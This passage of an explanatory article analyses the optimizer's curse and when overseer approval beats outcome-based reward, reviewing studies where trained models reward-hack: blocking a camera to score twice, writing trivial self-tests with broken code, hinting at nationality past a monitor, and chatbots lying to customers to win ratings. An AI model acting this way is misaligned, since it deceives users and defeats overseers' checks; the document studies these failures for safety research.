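If the ratings of ten equally good actions have independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1, each rating has a 16 percent chance of exceeding the action's true value by more than 1. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 82 percent, and the agent picks the action with the highest rating. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their figures for how far the chosen action's rating exceeds its true value on average, which is 0.85 with three actions and 1.54 with ten. With a hundred it is about 2.5, half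 the average distance between the highest and lowest of a hundred normal draws that Cook (2026) computes in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*. Going from ten actions to a hundred therefore adds only about one standard deviation.

Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that doesn't require the actions to be equally good. The winner's rating is at least as high as the truly best action's rating, and its true value is no higher than the best action's true value. The winner's rating therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best action's rating exceeds that action's true value. Because the ratings are unbiased, the best action's excess averages zero, so the winner's excess averages zero or more.

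Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, a post on his statistics blog, stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, not necessarily a bad decision. If ten actions are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the agent takes. The inflated rating does harm when the overseer compares the winner with something whose value is better known. If all ten actions are worth 0 and doing nothing is worth 1, the winner's average rating of 1.54 makes acting look better than doing nothing.

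The unpredictability of outcomes matters here only if it affects the ratings, as it does when the overseer bases them on a few remembered or simulated results. Suppose the pond's owner is considering ten food additives, none of which affects the average stock, and runs 25 independent simulations of the chaotic pond for each. The stock has a standard deviation of 35 fish, so the average of 25 runs has a standard deviation of 35/5 = 7. The best-looking additive will appear to raise the average stock from 50 to about 61 fish. About 94 times in 100, at least one additive will look better than digging out the pond, which really would raise the average to 55. In the calm pond, the simulations would show that all ten additives were useless.

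Errors that the ratings share reduce the problem. In an example of Smith and Winkler's, two actions are equally good, and each rating is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount, say 1. If the errors are independent, at least one rating is too high three times in four, so the top rating is too high by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 on average. If both ratings depend on the same mistaken assumption, they are too high or too low together, and the average excess is zero. The pond's owner could try to make the errors shared by starting the simulations for every additive from the same stocks, but if an additive changed the stock by even one fish in the first year, chaos would make the runs diverge within about seven years, and they would no longer share the same luck.

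The effect can also occur with a single action if the overseer approves it only when its rating is above zero. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) consider a harmful action whose true value is one standard deviation of the noise below zero. Its rating is above zero about 16 percent of the time, and in those cases the rating is too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average.

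The effect also appeared in language models that rewrote their own instructions. A program kept a rewrite if it scored better than the old version on a small set of test questions, and it reused the same questions every round. With 16 questions, the final scores were 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the models' accuracy on 600 questions not used in the selection. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points. Selecting the highest score inflates measured results like these in the same way that it inflates an overseer's judgments.

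Outcome-based training is also subject to the curse. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, updates its estimate of an action's value using the highest estimate among the actions available next. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains that this biases the updates upward even if every estimate was unbiased beforehand. Van Hasselt's variant, double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates from different data and uses one to pick the action and the other to value it.

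### Shrinking the ratings

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each rating toward a prior, which is the value the overseer would expect of such an action before examining it. If the true values and the noise are both normally distributed, and the noise is independent between actions, the adjusted rating is

α × rating + (1 − α) × prior mean, with α = (spread of true values)² / [(spread of true values)² + (judge's noise)²]

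where both spreads are standard deviations. When the noise is small, α is close to 1 and the rating hardly moves. When the noise is much larger than the real differences between actions, the adjusted rating stays close to the prior.

If the pond's owner knows that the effects of additives typically differ by only about 2 fish, then α = 4/(4 + 50) = 0.07, where 50 is the variance of an average of 25 runs. The estimate for the winning additive shrinks from 61 fish to 50 + 0.07 × 11, or just under 51, so digging out the pond is again the better choice.

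The correction works because the overseer knows an action's rating but not its true value. Even if ratings are right on average for actions of a given value, they are too high on average for actions with a given high rating, because many of those ratings were lucky. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that, with a correct prior, the adjusted rating of the chosen action is right on average. Choosing by adjusted ratings also gives results at least as good on average as choosing by raw ones.

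Shrinking ratings that have the same noise and prior doesn't change their order, but it can change which one is chosen when some are noisier than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charitable projects whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives. The estimates had errors of about 50 lives for half the projects and about 200 for the other half. Picking the highest raw estimate selected a poorly measured project 93 percent of the time and saved only about half as many lives as picking the highest estimate among the well-measured projects. The formula gives well-measured projects a weight of 0.8 and poorly measured ones 0.2, so a poorly measured project needs an estimate four times as high to compete. With these weights, the choice between the top project of each kind was right about 75 percent of the time, up from about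 30 percent without them.

The formula is hard to apply because an overseer rarely sees the true values, and so has to guess how much they vary and how large the errors are. A wrong prior adds its own bias, and treating shared errors as independent leads to overcorrection. Hu and Tang tested an acceptance rule based on this kind of shrinkage, and over whole runs it did not beat keeping whichever version scored higher.

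The overseer can correct for selection without a prior by rating the chosen action again, independently of the first rating. The new rating is right on average because it played no part in the selection. In Hu and Tang's experiments, estimating the gain on 64 unused test questions removed the average inflation of the reported gain, although any single estimate was still off by about 6 points. The overseer's second rating helps only if it doesn't repeat the mistakes of the first.

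### When the claim holds

Unpredictability adds no bias to an overseer's ratings if the overseer knows roughly how often each kind of outcome occurs, assigns a value to each kind, and reports the average of those values, weighted by frequency. The overseer must also base the ratings on an understanding of the system, or on enough past or simulated results for chance variation to average out.

Even then, the overseer can reliably rank two actions only if they differ by enough. To rank them correctly 95 times in 100, the gap between them plus the differential bias must be at least 2.3 times the standard deviation of the noise in a single rating. With a standard deviation of 2 fish, the threshold is 4.7 fish, and the enlarged pond's advantage of 5 just exceeds it.

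An agent that searches through many actions needs a larger gap between the better action and the rest. If the noise is normally distributed, the luckiest of a hundred equally poor actions will have a rating about 2.5 standard deviations too high, and the agent will choose a better action only if its rating is higher still. The overestimate can be far larger if the overseer's errors have a heavy tail.

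## When does approval teach an agent more than outcomes do?

Luck averages out to zero, so an agent that learns from outcomes still moves in the right direction on average, but it needs more trials when outcomes are erratic. Approval teaches it more per trial if the overseer's noise is small compared with the luck in the outcomes, and the overseer's bias towards one action over the other is well below the gap between their expected values. If that bias favours the worse action and exceeds the gap, approval teaches the agent to prefer the worse action, and outcomes are the better signal no matter how many trials the agent needs.

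### Luck and the number of trials

Many reinforcement learning methods use policy gradients, in which each trial changes the agent's preference for the action it took in proportion to the reward. For example, an agent might look after many chaotic ponds, digging out a random half of them and leaving the rest alone. Digging raises a pond's capacity from 100 to 110. The reward for each pond is its stock in year 20 minus 52.5, the average over both kinds of pond. Subtracting a fixed number doesn't change the average update, but it can make the updates vary less. When the two actions are equally likely, the usual formula multiplies the reward by ½ if the agent dug and by −½ if it didn't, then adds the result to the preference for digging.

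Calm ponds would hold 55 and 50 fish, so the rewards would be +2.5 and −2.5. Every trial would then raise the preference for digging by 1.25. In chaotic ponds the update still averages 1.25, but its standard deviation is about 18.6, and about 48 trials in 100 lower the preference.

The number of trials needed follows from the way averages behave. If an overseer observes n outcomes of each action, the difference between the two averages has a mean of Δ, the gap, and a variance of (σ₁² + σ₂²)/n, where σ₁² and σ₂² are the outcome variances of the two actions. For large n this difference is close to normally distributed, so it has the right sign 95 times in 100 when Δ is 1.645 times its standard deviation. Solving for n gives

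n = 1.645² × (σ₁² + σ₂²) / Δ²

The two ponds have variances of 1,250 and 1,512.5 and a gap of 5, so n = 2.71 × 2,762.5/25, or about 300 ponds of each kind.

The number of samples needed rises with the variance and falls with the square of the gap. If digging raised the capacity only to 105, the gap would be half as large and the overseer would need about 1,140 ponds of each kind. It takes about 65 tosses to distinguish the £10 bet on the biased coin from walking away, but about 6,800 for the £100 bet with the same £2 advantage. The formula also assumes that the variance is finite, which may not be true of a heavy-tailed distribution.

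Long tasks often add luck at every step. If a task has 50 steps, each with independent luck of the same size, the final result has 50 times the variance of a single step. It then takes about 50 times as many trials to learn from that result whether the first step was good. In the pond, luck can't build up indefinitely because the stock must stay between 0 and K. Once chaos has spread the possible stocks over that range, waiting longer delays the result but adds no more luck.

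### How many outcomes one rating replaces

Suppose the overseer rates each kind of pond once, before any digging, with a noise of 5 fish (standard deviation) and no bias toward either kind. The larger pond will get the higher rating 76 percent of the time. An overseer who relied on results would have to watch about 55 ponds of each kind to do as well. In training, approval-based and outcome-based updates both average 1.25, but their standard deviations are 2.5 and 18.6. Averaging about 55 outcome-based updates would reduce the 18.6 to 2.5.

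A differential bias against the larger pond reduces this advantage quickly:

| Bias against the larger pond (fish) | One rating of each is right | Observed ponds of each kind that do as well | 25 ratings of each are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 76% | 55 | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 71% | 35 | 99.8% |
| 2.5 | 64% | 14 | 96% |
| 4 | 56% | 2 | 76% |
| 5 | 50% | none | 50% |
| 7 | 39% | none | 8% |

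With a bias of 2.5, one rating of each pond is only as informative as observing about 14 ponds of each kind, but repeating the ratings still helps because the larger pond gets the higher rating on average. With a bias above 5, the smaller pond gets the higher rating on average, so more ratings make the ranking worse.

The third column follows from a break-even rule. If the overseer rates each action m times, with independent noise of standard deviation s, the ratings are as reliable as n* outcomes of each action, where

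n* = m × (σ₁² + σ₂²) / (2s²) × (1 + D/Δ)²

Here Δ is positive and D is the differential bias, which is negative when it favours the worse action. An overseer who can observe fewer than n* outcomes of each action should use the ratings, and one who can observe more should use the outcomes. This rule applies only when Δ + D is positive. When the sum is negative, the ratings are worse than a coin flip, and any number of outcomes is better.

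The middle factor compares luck with the judge's noise and is 55 for the ponds. The last factor is the share of the gap that survives the bias, squared. Without bias it equals 1, so the number of outcomes that a rating replaces depends on the gap only through the variances. A small gap slows both methods, but with a fixed bias it hurts approval far more. An overseer who underrates enlarged ponds by 2.5 fish will usually still favor raising the capacity to 150, which adds 25 fish, but the average of their ratings will wrongly count against raising it to 104, which adds 2. It may make sense to settle large differences by judgment and save the slow collection of results for close calls.

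### Advertising

Even a large experiment can fail to show whether an advertising campaign made money. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 field experiments with American retailers and brokerages, most of which reached millions of customers. The campaigns cost a total of $2.8 million. The median confidence interval for return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, too wide to distinguish a 40 percent loss from a 40 percent profit.

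The cause is that people's purchases vary by far more than it costs to show them an advertisement. Lewis and Rao report that the standard deviation of individual sales was commonly ten times the mean. If a campaign raises sales by 1 percent, the formula for n gives 2.71 × 200/0.01², or about 5.4 million people in each group. That fits their estimate that an informative experiment can easily need more than 10 million person-weeks.

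Lewis and Rao (2013) point out in an earlier draft, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, that a 1 percent rise in sales can decide whether an advertising campaign is worth running. Suppose customers spend an average of $10 a week, and half of that is profit. A 1 percent rise in sales then brings in 5 cents of profit per customer, so the campaign makes money if it costs 4 cents per customer and loses money if it costs 6. But weekly spending varies far more than that, with a standard deviation of about $100.

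Although the marketing manager's approval isn't affected by luck in the results, the firm has little reason to think it is accurate enough to help. Under the break-even rule, the manager's differential bias would have to be less than a cent per customer for the manager to get such a decision right on average. The noise that makes the experiments uninformative has also deprived the manager of feedback that might have corrected a bias.

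### Simulating the outcomes

The simplest way to combine judgment with results is repeated simulation. An overseer who averaged 50 simulated ponds would get a rating with a standard deviation of about 5 fish. Averaging 5,000 would reduce that to about half a fish, and almost all the remaining error would come from the simulator itself.

Those errors may partly cancel. If the simulator used a growth factor of 3.83 instead of the true 4, it would give an average stock of 54 fish for a capacity of 100 and about 59.4 for a capacity of 110. Each figure is about 4 fish too high, but the difference between them is 5.4, close to the true 5. A structural error that affected only one of the ponds would not cancel.

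Simulation can also bring back the behaviour that approval was meant to prevent. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with a language model that processed invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. In the data, nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. The model decided without using nationality when approval came from a judge that rated the rewritten text. When a frozen copy of the model finished the task instead, and approval was based on the copy's decision, the model learned to describe applicants of some nationalities more favourably, and this influenced the copy's decisions.

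### Subtracting the luck

Poker researchers have a method that keeps the real results but removes much of the luck from them. They need it because even long matches can be inconclusive. In 2015 the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days and lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is a compulsory bet). Professionals consider that a huge margin, but it was only on the edge of statistical significance, according to *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016).

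The method uses a judge's estimates to correct each result for the luck of the cards. Suppose a player gets a strong hand half the time and wins 12 chips with it on average, and otherwise gets a weak hand and loses 8, for an expected value of 2 chips a hand. A judge values the strong hand at +10 and the weak hand at −6, so its estimate before the deal is their average, 2. The method adds the judge's estimate before the deal minus its estimate after, which is 2 − 10 = −8 for a strong hand and 2 − (−6) = +8 for a weak one. The corrected results average 4 and 0 instead of 12 and −8, so the deal now moves the average result 2 chips above or below the expected value instead of 10, and the overall average is still 2.

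A worse judge might value the hands at +4 and −4. The corrections would then be −4 and +4, and the corrected results would average 8 and −4. This removes less luck, but the overall average is still 2. A judge who mixed up the two hands would increase the scatter without changing the average. The corrections always average zero because the odds of each deal are known, so an error of judgment increases variance but adds no bias. In approval-based reward, the same error would become part of the reward.

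AIVAT applies such corrections to every card dealt. If the researchers know a player's strategy, AIVAT also corrects for that player's random choices and averages over the other private cards the player could have held. Burch and colleagues simulated a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em between identical programs. AIVAT reduced the standard deviation of a hand's result from 25.96 chips to 8.10, so about a tenth as many hands gave the same precision. If Claudico's hands varied as much as these, it lost by about two standard errors, and the same reduction would have made that margin more than six.

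The method removes more luck when the judge's estimates are more accurate. In a much smaller poker game, where the estimates were almost perfect for the strategies being played, the method cut the standard deviation by 99.8 percent with only one player's strategy known. When the opponent called or raised at random, the estimates were less accurate and the reduction fell to 75 percent.

The judge must also commit to the estimates before seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm (2026) demonstrated this in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, using hands that the program Pluribus had played against human professionals at six-player tables. Pluribus lost chips overall, but AIVAT had shown that it was the stronger player, and Kim and Sandholm confirmed that analysis. When they fitted the estimates to the same hands to minimize the scatter, every player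 appeared to be winning more than 2 big blinds a hand, about twenty times what poker players consider an immense win rate. Players can't all win in a game where one player's gain is another's loss. By fitting the estimates differently, they could "prove" either that a player had won or that the same player had lost. They also found that giving less weight to uncertain estimates could reduce the number of hands needed by up to 43 percent, at the risk of some bias.

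Outside games, an overseer rarely knows the odds. Suppose the supplier agrees to a £400 refund one time in four, but the overseer believes the chance is 35 percent. The overseer correctly values agreement at £380 and refusal at −£20, and so expects 0.35 × 380 − 0.65 × 20 = £120 before the reply, when the true expected value is £80. Adding this £120 to the result and subtracting the value of the actual reply makes every result £120. This removes all the luck, but because the odds are guessed, it gives the same figure as the overseer's approval would, including the £40 bias.

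### Predicting late results from early ones

If the results that matter take years to arrive, an overseer can observe early results and use them to predict the later ones. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, developed a version of this for trials of social programmes. They learn how early results predict late ones from a separate group of people for whom both are known. They then predict the late results of everyone in the trial, and compare the predictions for people who received the programme with those for people who didn't.

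Athey and colleagues tested their method on a Californian scheme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, a lottery assigned about 4,400 people to the programme and about 1,000 to a comparison group. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's later results and used three other places in California to estimate how early results relate to later ones. With six quarters of early data, the method estimated an effect of 6.1 points, with a standard error of 0.6. Assuming that the effect in those six quarters would last gave an estimate of 11.7 points, which was too high because the programme's benefit later faded.

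The standard error is smaller because the method replaces each person's later history with an average for similar people, which removes the effect of luck after the sixth quarter. But a small standard error doesn't show that the estimate is right. With only one quarter of data, the method's estimate of 1.1 points was badly wrong, despite a standard error of 0.3.

The method requires a fair comparison between participants and non-participants, and it also depends on two assumptions. The programme must affect the late result only through the early results measured, and the link between early and late results must be the same in both samples. Athey and colleagues show that the bias from breaking the first assumption is small if the programme has little effect outside the early measures, or if those measures nearly identify who took part. Without a limit on how large the late results can be,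 these data can't rule out an effect of any size.

The first assumption fails completely for the pond. Because fish stocks change chaotically, an overseer with data from ordinary ponds would find that the stocks in the first few years don't help predict the stock in year 20. The overseer would predict 50 fish for every pond, including the enlarged ones, and so would estimate no benefit from digging, although the true benefit is 5 fish. To avoid this error, the overseer would have to record each pond's capacity and know its effect, which is the understanding that approval needs.

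Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar compromise for training. The agent learns from the real rewards of the next few steps, and the overseer's approval stands in for everything after that. They tested it in a small grid world where an agent has to push a box into a hole watched by a camera. An agent that plans far enough ahead learns to block the camera with one box so that it can earn the reward twice. With accurate approval, an agent that looked only one step ahead did the task as intended. As they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but longer horizons also made it more likely to block the camera. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon let the agent perform well without blocking the camera.

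### Who has to predict the consequences?

Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that relying on approval is a serious handicap. To rate an action beforehand, the overseer must foresee every way it could succeed, so they may need to be much more intelligent than the agent. An overseer who rewards outcomes needs only to recognize a good outcome, and the training procedure identifies which actions led to it. Ngo's examples include judging a speech after the audience has reacted and a business idea after someone has tried it.

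Rohin Shah, later a co-author of the MONA paper, answered that someone has to predict the consequences, because nobody can wait 100 years to give feedback on a single action. If the overseer doesn't do it, he argued, the agent will, and we can't yet trust an agent to choose what we would consider good. Ngo granted that plans lasting years or decades require prediction under either method. But Ngo expected most training to take place in simulations, where results are easy to obtain, and thought that a deployed agent could still receive rewards for what it did a week or a month earlier.

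Ngo also pointed out that any approval signal can be converted into an ordinary reward that makes the same behaviour optimal. The reward for a step is its approval minus the discounted approval of the best action available next. If a step has an approval of 100, the best next action has 90, and the discount factor is 0.9, the reward is 100 − 81 = 19. An agent that adds up rewards recovers the original figure, since 19 + 0.9 × 90 = 100. Shah replied that the overseer has already worked out how much each action contributes, and an agent trained on the converted reward would have to relearn it. The conversion therefore loses much of the saving in trials that made approval attractive.

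Shah's main argument was that a small mistake in specifying a reward can encourage disastrous behaviour, while a small mistake in approval probably won't. In one boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race, and Shah thought a person rating each action would not have approved. Ngo doubted this difference, because an overseer watching closely enough to withhold approval could also correct the reward.

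An experiment by Farquhar and colleagues supports Shah on this point, though in a setting they designed to show the problem. A language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, thorough or not, and for code that passed them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write easy tests and poor code. Training each step separately on the same rewards gave a lower measured reward but better results on hidden tests. Passing its own tests was a biased measure of the model's success, and training on more trials of a biased measure reinforces the error. The break-even rule therefore applies only when the outcome measure's bias is small compared with the gap.

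By the end, Ngo and Shah agreed that their main disagreement was whether people can judge actions without estimating their consequences. Shah thought they could, and expected overseers to be more capable than the agents they train, for example because other AI systems would help them. But he accepted that an overseer training a more intelligent agent would probably have to look at consequences. In terms of the break-even rule, Ngo's worry is that the differential bias grows as an agent's options go beyond what the overseer understands. Shah's worry is that long plans yield almost no observed outcomes, so any rating better than a coin flip is worth having. Both worries may be correct for a long plan by a very capable agent.

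### Long horizons

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that long tasks are hard to learn from outcomes even when luck has little effect on the final score. If every step has some chance of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching a meaningful reward falls exponentially with the number of steps. With a 10 percent chance per step, about 35 percent of attempts survive 10 steps, but only about 0.5 percent survive 50. The problem is milder in games, which have few legal moves and let a program return to an earlier position and try another move. Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives. They wrote when GPT-3 was a leading language model, and Farquhar and colleagues have since noted that developers increasingly train language models on tasks with several steps. The exponential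 fall makes such training inefficient but evidently doesn't rule it out.

Barak and Edelman also argue that intelligence brings diminishing returns over long horizons, because real situations are often chaotic and even the best forecaster eventually does no better than a simple rule of thumb. As evidence, they cite Swedish army tests in which chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average and doctors about 1.2. This evidence is weak because the scores show who gets these jobs, not how much better a cleverer person would do them.

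If the agent can't forecast events beyond some horizon any better than the overseer can, Ngo's demand on the overseer is easier to meet. But the overseer still needs to know how an action changes the average outcome, and that can take skill even where nobody can forecast events, as with the enlarged pond.

### Move 37

In Go, outcomes have nearly every advantage over approval. The rules define winning exactly, and a program can play itself as often as its computers allow. Suppose that AlphaGo's thirty-seventh move against Lee Sedol raised the chance of winning by 2 percentage points over an ordinary move, but that an overseer would have underrated it by 10 points (both figures are invented). More ratings from that overseer would not have taught the program to play it. If the rest of the game varies and each side wins about half the time, then by the formula for n, about 3,400 games after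 each move would be enough to rank the two moves correctly 95 times in 100. A program can easily play that many games against itself. Ngo thought that having to understand the value of each move before training on it would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades.

Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback to keep an agent from learning harmful strategies that people can't understand. They recommend against using their method on current systems, whose failures people can usually still detect and fix. They intend it for much more capable agents in settings where success is hard to measure.

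An agent might recover some of the loss by explaining an action before the overseer rates it. Farquhar and colleagues allow this, but warn that persuasive explanations could make it easier to win approval for bad actions. An explanation also has to be short enough for the overseer to follow. Barak and Edelman give the example of a queen sacrifice in chess that is right only because the player has a good answer to every possible reply, and to every reply after that. The full explanation is an enormous tree of moves, and an overseer who can't follow it has to play the game out and see who wins.

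## How biased are overseers' judgments in experiments?

An overseer's differential bias can be as large as the difference in value between the actions they are comparing. In one study, shoppers were about equally satisfied with a misleading chatbot and a more honest one until they found out what they had bought. In another, expert reviewers overrated a language model's research ideas by one to two points out of ten, relative to ideas written by people. The shoppers believed false claims, and the reviewers often assumed that an untested idea would work, so neither error came from chaos.

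To measure differential bias, an experimenter needs ratings of two kinds of action, made before the outcome, and a good estimate of each kind's average value. Few experiments have both. Some use artificial approval, which shows how an agent performs under errors of a known size but not how large people's errors are. Others count how often judges pick the better of two options, which mixes bias with noise.

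### Artificial errors in approval

Farquhar and colleagues used artificial approval in their grid-world test, in which an agent can block a camera to score twice. The agent gets 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. For the approval signal, they calculated how well an ideal agent, which pushes in only one box, would do from each position, and added random errors that averaged zero.

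Small errors can outweigh the difference in approval between a good step and a bad one, because a single step changes the expected reward so little. An ideal agent that is k steps from finishing can expect about 1 − 0.01k, so a step towards the goal earns only about 0.02 more approval than a step away from it. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.02, an agent that looks one step ahead will prefer the wrong step about 24 percent of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.9, one of the levels tested, this rises to 49 percent. A longer horizon helps because the agent then also counts the reward of 1 for the box.

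Agents without any approval needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but they were better at avoiding the camera trick than agents with very noisy approval (errors of 0.9).

Farquhar and colleagues added these errors to the calculated values and used the result as the approval signal. Their description suggests that each position kept the same error throughout training. If so, judging a step again would not have removed the error, and it would have been a bias rather than noise in the sense used so far. These biases would have pointed in random directions, whereas a real overseer's mistakes may all point the same way. For example, someone who doesn't understand what the camera is for might overrate every move that blocks it. The test did not include errors of that kind.

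The programming experiment, in which a language model wrote both the tests and the code, did include a systematic error. The judge ignored whether the tests differed from one another, so ten copies of a trivial test could score as well as ten different ones. For a problem about sorting a list, the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged.

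The judge rated varied and simple tests equally even though the varied ones were better, so its differential bias was as large as the gap in quality. When the model was trained to optimize only one step ahead, it gained nothing by repeating a test and its tests stayed more varied, so approval that ignored the difference in quality was good enough here. If the judge had even slightly preferred simple tests, the model would probably have learned to write them under either training method.

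### Approval based on a simulated decision

In the loan test, a correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1. An agent that relied on the applicant's cash flow would be right 70 percent of the time and average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. An agent that used nationality, against the overseer's wishes, could average 1.

The agent scored about 0.4 when its training looked one step ahead and its approval came from a monitor that read the rewritten application. Farquhar and colleagues tested whether nationality affected its decisions by changing only the nationality on each application. The agent's score hardly changed, while the score of an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning dropped sharply. In the same test, nationality also affected decisions when approval came from a frozen model's loan decision.

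The bias here was in the measure of success rather than in anyone's forecast. The score gave up to 0.6 extra for using nationality, which the overseer considered wrong, and approval based on the score carried that error into training. The same would have happened if a person had predicted the score perfectly and approved accordingly.

The test provides little evidence about how good the monitor's judgment has to be. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning still hinted at nationality through the tone of the summary and did not mention it openly. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The monitor may therefore have had little to correct.

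### Approval that the agent can inflate

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, a person usually rates a conversation right after it ends. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the conversation leads to a purchase whose quality the buyer discovers only later (*RLHS*).

In the main setting, a customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a shop offers three options. The chatbot can see each product's features and price, but the customer can't see the features and has to ask. Buying nothing has a utility of 0, and buying a product without the feature has a utility of −1. The utility of buying a product with the feature is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product has a utility of 1.

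A large language model played the customer, who compared conversations with two chatbots and chose the more satisfying one. One version of the customer chose immediately. The other first made a simulated purchase and learned whether the product had the required feature. Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on these choices with two standard methods. PPO trains the chatbot by trial and error against a model of the customer's preferences, and DPO adjusts it directly from the recorded choices. Satisfaction in this table runs from −1 to 1:

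| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, feedback after the simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, feedback after the simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With PPO and immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied but would have done better to leave the shop without buying anything. Since no purchase is worth less than −1, an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent bought something without the feature they needed. As training went on, satisfaction rose while utility fell. Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern with chatbots that recommended restaurants and online courses.

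Suppose that none of the three televisions has 8K resolution. An honest chatbot says so, the customer leaves, and the utility is 0. A dishonest chatbot claims that the cheapest one has it, and the customer is 95 percent sure of this (an invented figure). The customer then values the purchase at 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9, although its actual value is −1. Honesty is better by 1, but a differential bias of 1.9 in favour of the lie makes it look better than honesty by 0.9.

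The chatbot can raise a rating given before the outcome by giving better advice or by making the customer more optimistic, and training reinforces whichever works. Chance hardly matters in this shop, because the products' features are fixed and the chatbot can usually look them up. The variation in outcomes from a chaotic process doesn't depend on what the overseer believes, but training selects for answers that the overseer overrates, so the bias can grow as training continues.

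Liang and colleagues also tested the trained chatbots on 200 people. Each person was told which feature to look for, consulted one of two chatbots, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the simulated outcome |
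| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

If we take the second rating as the true value, the study directly measures differential bias. The second chatbot was better by 3.71 − 2.65 = 1.06 points, but people first rated it 0.05 points lower. Their differential bias was 1.11 points in favour of the worse chatbot, enough to hide the whole gap. With about a hundred people per chatbot, chance could easily produce the initial 0.05-point difference, so the study doesn't show that people preferred the worse one.

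The participants chose among prepared questions and answers and did not spend their own money, so real shoppers might have been more careful. The training relied on a simulated customer. In a separate check, the simulated customer's preference matched that of the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios, but this result is still compatible with a true agreement rate of about 75 percent.

### The dispute over hindsight

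Liang and colleagues conclude that overseers should see a simulated outcome before rating the chatbot. They argue that the simulator need not be very accurate, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot says, so training doesn't reward the chatbot for distorting them. When the chatbot's own smaller model simulated the outcomes, PPO still gave a positive utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the larger simulator.

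They also prove a limit on the error that remains when the overseer sees only the next N steps. If γ is the discount factor and R is the range of possible rewards per step, the estimated difference in utility between two ways of acting is wrong by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × R / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the limit is 9 for N = 0 steps, about 1.1 for 20 and about 0.05 for 50. The limit shrinks as N grows because discounting gives distant rewards little weight. The limit doesn't cover errors in the simulation.

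Farquhar and colleagues reply that showing the overseer outcomes would solve one problem but bring back the multi-step reward hacking that their method is meant to prevent, as in the loan test. Reward hacking is their term for an agent earning a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method does not prevent single-step reward hacking, such as a chatbot flattering or misleading a customer. An agent trained with the method still has an incentive to make the overseer think an action will turn out well. They would rather improve the overseer's judgment of single steps by other means.

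The two experiments differ in how well the outcome measure matched what the person wanted. In the shop experiment, checking whether the television had 8K resolution captured most of what the customer wanted, and hindsight removed a bias. In the loan experiment, the score rewarded something the overseer had ruled out, and a simulated outcome introduced a bias. Neither result shows that one kind of feedback is better in general.

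One failure that Liang and colleagues report falls between these cases. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, and the list did not show whether a third did. A chatbot trained on simulated outcomes said that only the $950 model qualified. The customer bought it and found that it had the racks. The utility was 770/950 = 0.81 instead of 1, but the customer could not tell from the outcome because they never learned that the $770 model also had the racks.

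The shoppers' bias came from relying on the chatbot for facts as well as from rating too early. Someone who could read the product list would have known that the recommended television lacked the feature and could have given the advice a lower rating before the purchase. When Liang and colleagues showed the simulated customers full information after the purchase, satisfaction and utility rose together. Showing them the same information before the purchase might have worked just as well.

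### Research ideas before and after execution

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared experts' scores for research ideas with the scores the same ideas received after someone had carried them out. No agent was trying to win over the judges. Researchers wrote 19 of the ideas and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 24, all about new ways of prompting language models.

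Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and gave each one an idea at random from a topic they had chosen, without saying who or what had written it. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on experiments and a short paper. Another 58 experts, also unaware of the source, then reviewed the results. The scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, changed as follows:

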